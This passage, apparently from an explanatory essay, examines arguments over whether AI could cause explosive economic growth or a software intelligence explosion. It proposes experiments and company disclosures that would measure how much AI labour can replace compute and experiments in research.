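Erdil and Besiroglu reply that governments would find it hard to hold back something as valuable as AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, skilled workers left anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The cost of training a given AI system also falls quickly, so a government that wanted to restrict AI would need more and more surveillance.

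This reply works better for rules about building AI than for the rules on Clancy's list, because smuggling can't get a company an approved drug or a legal power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse's stronger reply is that a few countries with looser rules could grow so fast that others would feel pressure to follow. Clancy objects that such arguments assume AI will be powerful. If the other bottlenecks keep the gains small, governments will feel less pressure to change their rules.

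**Slow adoption.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think AI will spread slowly even where the law allows it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that people and organisations can change only so fast, however quickly the methods improve. One of their precedents is electricity, which had little effect on factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory.

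AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, so the slow adoption of electricity may be too pessimistic a guide for office work. It seems a better guide for hospitals and factories. The argument also applies more to the use of technology than to its invention. AI could speed up discovery a great deal while most of the discoveries waited years to be adopted. But research laboratories also have to change how they work.

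Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of their nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if each had an independent 10% chance of preventing it, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would. They reply that the chances are not independent. If AI turns out to be good at getting around one bottleneck, it will probably be good at getting around others, so the combined chance is lower than 61%.

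That answers someone who thinks a single obstacle will block growth everywhere, but Clancy expects different obstacles to slow different parts of the economy, such as materials in one industry, missing data in another and licences in a third. Industries with no such obstacle would grow quickly, their products would become cheap, and they would shrink as a share of the economy, as in the example with two halves. Showing that each obstacle is too weak to stop growth on its own is therefore not enough to answer him.

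### What researchers have measured so far

Software should be one of the easiest places to see an effect, because programmers adopted AI early and need no laboratories. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

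Weak links would produce roughly this pattern. If writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. But the figures also fit other explanations. Programmers may have used AI for changes that weren't worth making before, or split their work into smaller pieces, and some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. The flat downloads suggest that people's time and attention for new software are also a limit.

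The evidence from science has a similar gap. Natural scientists who adopted AI have published many more papers, but the tools probably explain only part of this, and more papers don't necessarily lead to more new products. AlphaFold has had a much clearer effect on the study of proteins, but AlphaFold is a specialised system for one problem, so it tells us little about the effect of a general-purpose AI researcher.

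For a few months, one study seemed to fill this gap. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large company that had given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in effectively random order. Reportedly, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and new product prototypes rose by 17%. The paper appeared to trace the effect of AI from idea to product. Prominent economists praised it, and newspapers covered it widely.

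In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public site where it was posted. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. No journal had published the paper, and readers could not check the data because the company was anonymous.

MIT's decision means that the 44% figure should not count as evidence for or against AI helping materials scientists. The paper became prominent quickly because there was little else to cite. The study of software releases is a better guide to what AI does today, but it covers tools that help people with part of their work, while the forecasts of a century of progress in a decade are about systems that would replace researchers altogether.

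## What research would supply the missing theory?

Researchers could measure many of the quantities that forecasters now have to guess, although some of the studies would be expensive and others would need records that only AI companies hold. The table pairs the main unknowns with studies that could measure them.

| Unknown | Possible study | Result favouring fast acceleration | Result favouring slower progress |
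|---|---|---|---|
| Can thinking replace experiments? | Give research teams random amounts of labour and compute | Extra labour helps a lot with compute fixed | Extra labour achieves little without extra compute |
| How much do researchers get in each other's way? | Give some projects 100 AI agents for a week and others 10 agents for ten weeks | Both make similar progress | The larger groups make much less |
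| How much is a better AI system worth? | Assign older and newer models to researchers at random | Research output rises by more than 15% per point on Epoch's index | It rises by much less |
| Do small tests predict large models? | Retrain the best small-scale ideas with far more compute | Most of them still work | Many stop working |
| Can AI speed up laboratory science? | Give AI tools to laboratories at random | Each experiment produces more confirmed results | Each produces about as many as before |
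| What would ten times the research do? | Multiply the budgets of randomly chosen fields | Progress keeps rising with funding | Progress levels off |

### A trial inside an AI company

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that experiments would now teach us more than further theory or statistical analysis of existing data. This is because existing data can leave out relevant research. For example, they tried to measure research on language models by counting published papers on language processing. The count missed some of the work behind the Transformer, which uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting AI companies' staff and chips also misses academic research.

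Companies also tend to give the most compute to the projects they find most promising, so the success of those projects doesn't show how much the compute contributed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much those researchers improve AI software. Varying compute alone would not show whether labour can replace it, a question on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest giving teams random amounts of both compute and labour.

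Such a trial needs four groups. Suppose a company sets up several dozen projects, all starting from the same program for training a small language model. Each project has three months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a hidden test. AI agents supply the labour, because a company can add more of them more easily than it can add people. Group A gets one unit of labour and one of compute, group B gets ten times the labour, group C ten times the compute, and group D ten times both.

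The outcome is how many times each project doubles efficiency, compared with the average in group A. The table shows what the usual formula for research effort predicts if labour and compute have equal weight and λ, which measures crowding, is 0.75.

| Group | Labour | Compute | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
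| C | 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

To tell which column is right, the company multiplies the results for B and C and compares the product with D. If σ is 0.5, the product is about 2.5, well below 5.6, so labour and compute are complements and there is a limit to what extra researchers can achieve. If σ is 2.58, the product is nearly 10, so labour and compute are good substitutes. This comparison works whatever the value of λ.

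Without group D, the company could confuse a shortage of compute with crowding. If ten times the labour multiplied progress by 2.4, σ could be 1 and λ 0.75, or σ could be 0.7 and λ 1. Group D would make 5.6 times as much progress as group A if λ is 0.75, and ten times as much if λ is 1.

The increases have to be large. Suppose chance alone typically changes a project's progress by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. If σ is 0.5, a trial with tenfold increases needs about 12 projects in each group for an 80% chance of showing that σ is below 1. A trial that only doubled the inputs would need about 1,000 in each group. Milder bottlenecks are harder to detect. If σ is 0.8, even the tenfold trial needs about 130 projects in each group.

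If a unit of labour and a unit of compute each cost $50,000, the version with 12 projects per group would cost about $26 million. That is too expensive for most universities but affordable for a leading AI company. A cheaper method is to hold a lottery among requests for extra compute that managers consider borderline, much as economists compared grant applications near the cutoff. But those requests would rarely be for ten times the usual budget.

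The cheapest suggestion from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the example above, doubling labour alone raises progress by 24% if σ is 0.5 and by 33% if σ is 2.58, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

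Using AI agents creates another problem. Group B might make little progress because it lacked compute, or because its agents had found every improvement they could, as seems to have happened in METR's NanoGPT experiment. Repeating the trial with newer agents, or with some human teams, would help separate the two explanations.

A simpler trial could measure the value of a better AI model. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. A company could give some projects its newest AI model and others the previous one, then compare how much the two groups improve the software. With the same variation between projects, detecting a 15% difference would take about 200 projects for each AI model. If the AI models were eight index points apart, the threshold would be roughly a threefold difference,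 which a handful of projects could detect. However, the result would only be an average over the eight points.

Comparing two models could also reduce the selection problem in METR's trial of AI coding tools, because people who refuse to work without AI might accept a slightly older model.

### Would small-scale results carry over?

Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments to measure how often improvements found on small models still help large ones. The company could take every improvement from the four-group trial, whether or not it looked impressive, and test it at ten, a hundred and a thousand times the compute. If small tests reliably predict what works at scale, automated researchers could learn a great deal without many large experiments. The last step, showing that an idea works at the frontier, takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

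Even a successful scaling experiment would not show whether algorithms can keep improving when compute stops growing. The usual model assumes that capability is

C = A × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000 in both models. If A and T double together, C rises to 40,000 in both. But if only A doubles, C rises to 20,000 in the usual model and stays at 10,000 in the alternative. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so the past record can't easily distinguish between the two.

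A prize for improving models at fixed compute would be a useful test because it would give researchers a reason to look for such improvements. The NanoGPT competition is similar, but its model is tiny. A prize for a model a thousand times larger would be much more informative.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how much progress comes from data, since a large share would make them less confident in an intelligence explosion. Patel and Han have since done this for small models, but no comparable public test exists for the largest ones.

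### Records that only the companies have

Companies could also help by publishing records they may already keep. Cunningham and colleagues identify the biggest gaps as how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems.

Spending matters because it shows outsiders what managers think each input is worth. A manager who expected another dollar of compute to achieve more than another dollar of salaries would move money into compute until another dollar of either seemed equally useful. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the manager's estimate of the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. These estimates could be wrong, but they come from the best-informed people.

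If a company published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI systems, that one figure could narrow the argument considerably. With a share of 5%, even the more favourable of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use would put the response of research effort to AI capability at only about 0.015, a tenth of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Total spending is harder to interpret. When a company's research budget doubles and the price of compute halves, its research effort doubles if it spends everything on salaries and quadruples if it spends everything on compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index for research alongside their budgets.

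*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Several concern whether people can still supervise AI research, but others track how far automation has gone, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how companies divide their compute. These measures work best together. A company might hire more researchers as AI improves, because people become more valuable while they still do the tasks AI can't. If those researchers also spent less time writing code and more time checking AI's code, that would be clearer evidence of automation, though it still wouldn't show how much faster research had become.

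Companies have published some of this since. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on contributors' productivity, AI's role in development, the resources it uses and its ability to oversee agents. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) says that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

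In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Economists want a similar figure for AI's share of advances, but this one measures work rather than results, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR's economists call the recent releases useful but say companies could publish many more facts.

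### Evidence from outside the companies

Changes in the supply of chips could serve as natural experiments. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Economists could compare how fast algorithms improved at the affected companies and at similar companies elsewhere, before and after each change. A slowdown at the affected companies would suggest that research depends heavily on compute.

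A speed-up would be ambiguous, because researchers might have found good substitutes for chips or might have worked on efficiency at the expense of new abilities. The affected companies could also stockpile chips in advance or train their models on the answers of foreign models. Construction delays might offer a cleaner comparison. If a data centre opens six months late because of a fault in its power supply, the company loses compute for a reason unrelated to its research, and its records could show what its teams failed to finish.

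Histories of research help most when they record effort as well as results. In April 2026 METR classified the contributions that people and AI agents had made to the NanoGPT competition, which has an unusually complete public history. But according to a summary of *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, that history includes only ideas that worked. If agents tried a thousand ideas for each success and people tried ten, the difference would not appear in the record.

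Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances come mainly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers. Talented people often join those companies, so the best evidence would come from researchers who move between companies with more and less compute.

For physical science, the most useful trial would copy the four-group design. Some laboratories would get an AI system to plan their work, some would get more equipment and technicians, some both and some neither. If AI alone greatly raised the number of useful materials or drug candidates, that would show that thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Outside laboratories should confirm the discoveries and an independent auditor should hold the raw data, because nobody could check the withdrawn study of materials scientists.

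### Forecasts that could change

Forecasters can help researchers choose which measurements to make first. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They asked whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

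| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their answers. Both groups would have learned much less from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. Tests built from month-long projects are therefore worth the expense.

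Such tests would not settle the argument about what faster AI progress would do to the world. The pilot also included questions about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, similarly found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, rather than when it will arrive.

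The pilot had only 18 participants, so its medians could easily have come out differently. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some may have interpreted the definitions differently. Forecasts are useful here for showing which evidence people say would change their minds, but they contain no new evidence about causes.

### Why there is so little of this research

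Commercial secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Details of spending or research decisions could help a competitor. Companies also have a reason to publish flattering results and leave out weak ones, so the available figures may be a biased sample.

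Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets and still show how research spending is changing. They would be much less useful for estimating causal effects, because economists need to compare companies that changed their inputs with companies that did not.

The necessary skills are also spread across several professions. Economists know how to separate causes from trends but can't usually run an experiment on a company's computers. AI researchers can, but they have little professional reason to study the productivity of their own field. Historians know how particular inventions came about, but their accounts rarely contain the yearly figures on effort that a growth model needs. Ho and Whitfill add that few people have studied the software intelligence explosion rigorously,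 and that those few used methods that suited their training or cost little.

Large changes in research effort are rare, so even well-funded economists have had few to study. They may become more common as AI companies hand more of their research to AI agents. A company can't easily recreate how its teams worked before such a change, so there is good reason to start collecting that data now.

### Attempts to organise it

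In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new academic field, progress studies. According to LessWrong's *Progress Studies*, they had noticed that no intellectual movement was trying to understand progress or speed it up. The field has produced many histories of single inventions. One is about why nobody built a modern bicycle until the late 1800s, although it needed no advanced science. Bad roads, poor materials or a lack of interest could each explain such a delay, and a single history is often not enough to show which one did. A collection of histories that included failed ideas would be better evidence.

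Some governments now study how to fund research well, and Britain's Metascience Unit runs experiments on it. Most such experiments change how a funder chooses projects, but a funder could also test the effects of a large increase in research. Multiplying the budget of an average area in the NIH study by ten would cost about $365 million more. Doing this in a few randomly chosen areas might show whether patents then keep rising steadily, rise more slowly or level off. The trial would have to last long enough for universities to train new scientists. It would also be politically difficult, because researchers in the areas that weren't chosen would complain.

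The Elasticity Institute is the newest attempt and the one most focused on AI. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* describes it as a recently formed group of economists. All nine people who wrote the data requests discussed above belong to it, and METR has supported their work. The economists plan to run surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies, and want to measure the return to research when progress is no longer steady. What they can learn will depend on how much access the companies give them.

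### Is a general theory possible?

Some sceptics doubt that more data would produce a theory. They think every major technology depends on its own mixture of people, institutions and accidents, so there is no general law to discover. Kelly and colleagues' account of the Industrial Revolution gives this view some support because it includes many historical accidents. Fisher and Severini, who trace the dispute over AI's effects to rival views of history, come close to this view. The results of a trial on today's language models might not apply to a different kind of AI in 2035.

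Even if they are right about a general theory, narrower estimates would still be useful. Doctors don't need a complete theory of the body to learn from a trial that a drug lowers blood pressure. A company that knew how far its AI agents could make up for a shortage of chips this year could make a better forecast for next year, even if the same number didn't apply to steam engines or cancer drugs.

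A commenter on a repost of Ho and Whitfill's article thought researchers should instead study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty learning on the job. That work would help predict when AI could take over the remaining tasks. It would not show how much faster research would go afterwards, so forecasters need both kinds of study.

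Researchers can also test the sceptics' claim by repeating the same trial every six months with new AI models. If σ and λ stayed roughly constant while AI capabilities rose, forecasters could reasonably use the same values for forecasts a few years ahead. If the values changed unpredictably from one generation of models to the next, even a well-measured elasticity would soon be out of date, and the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.
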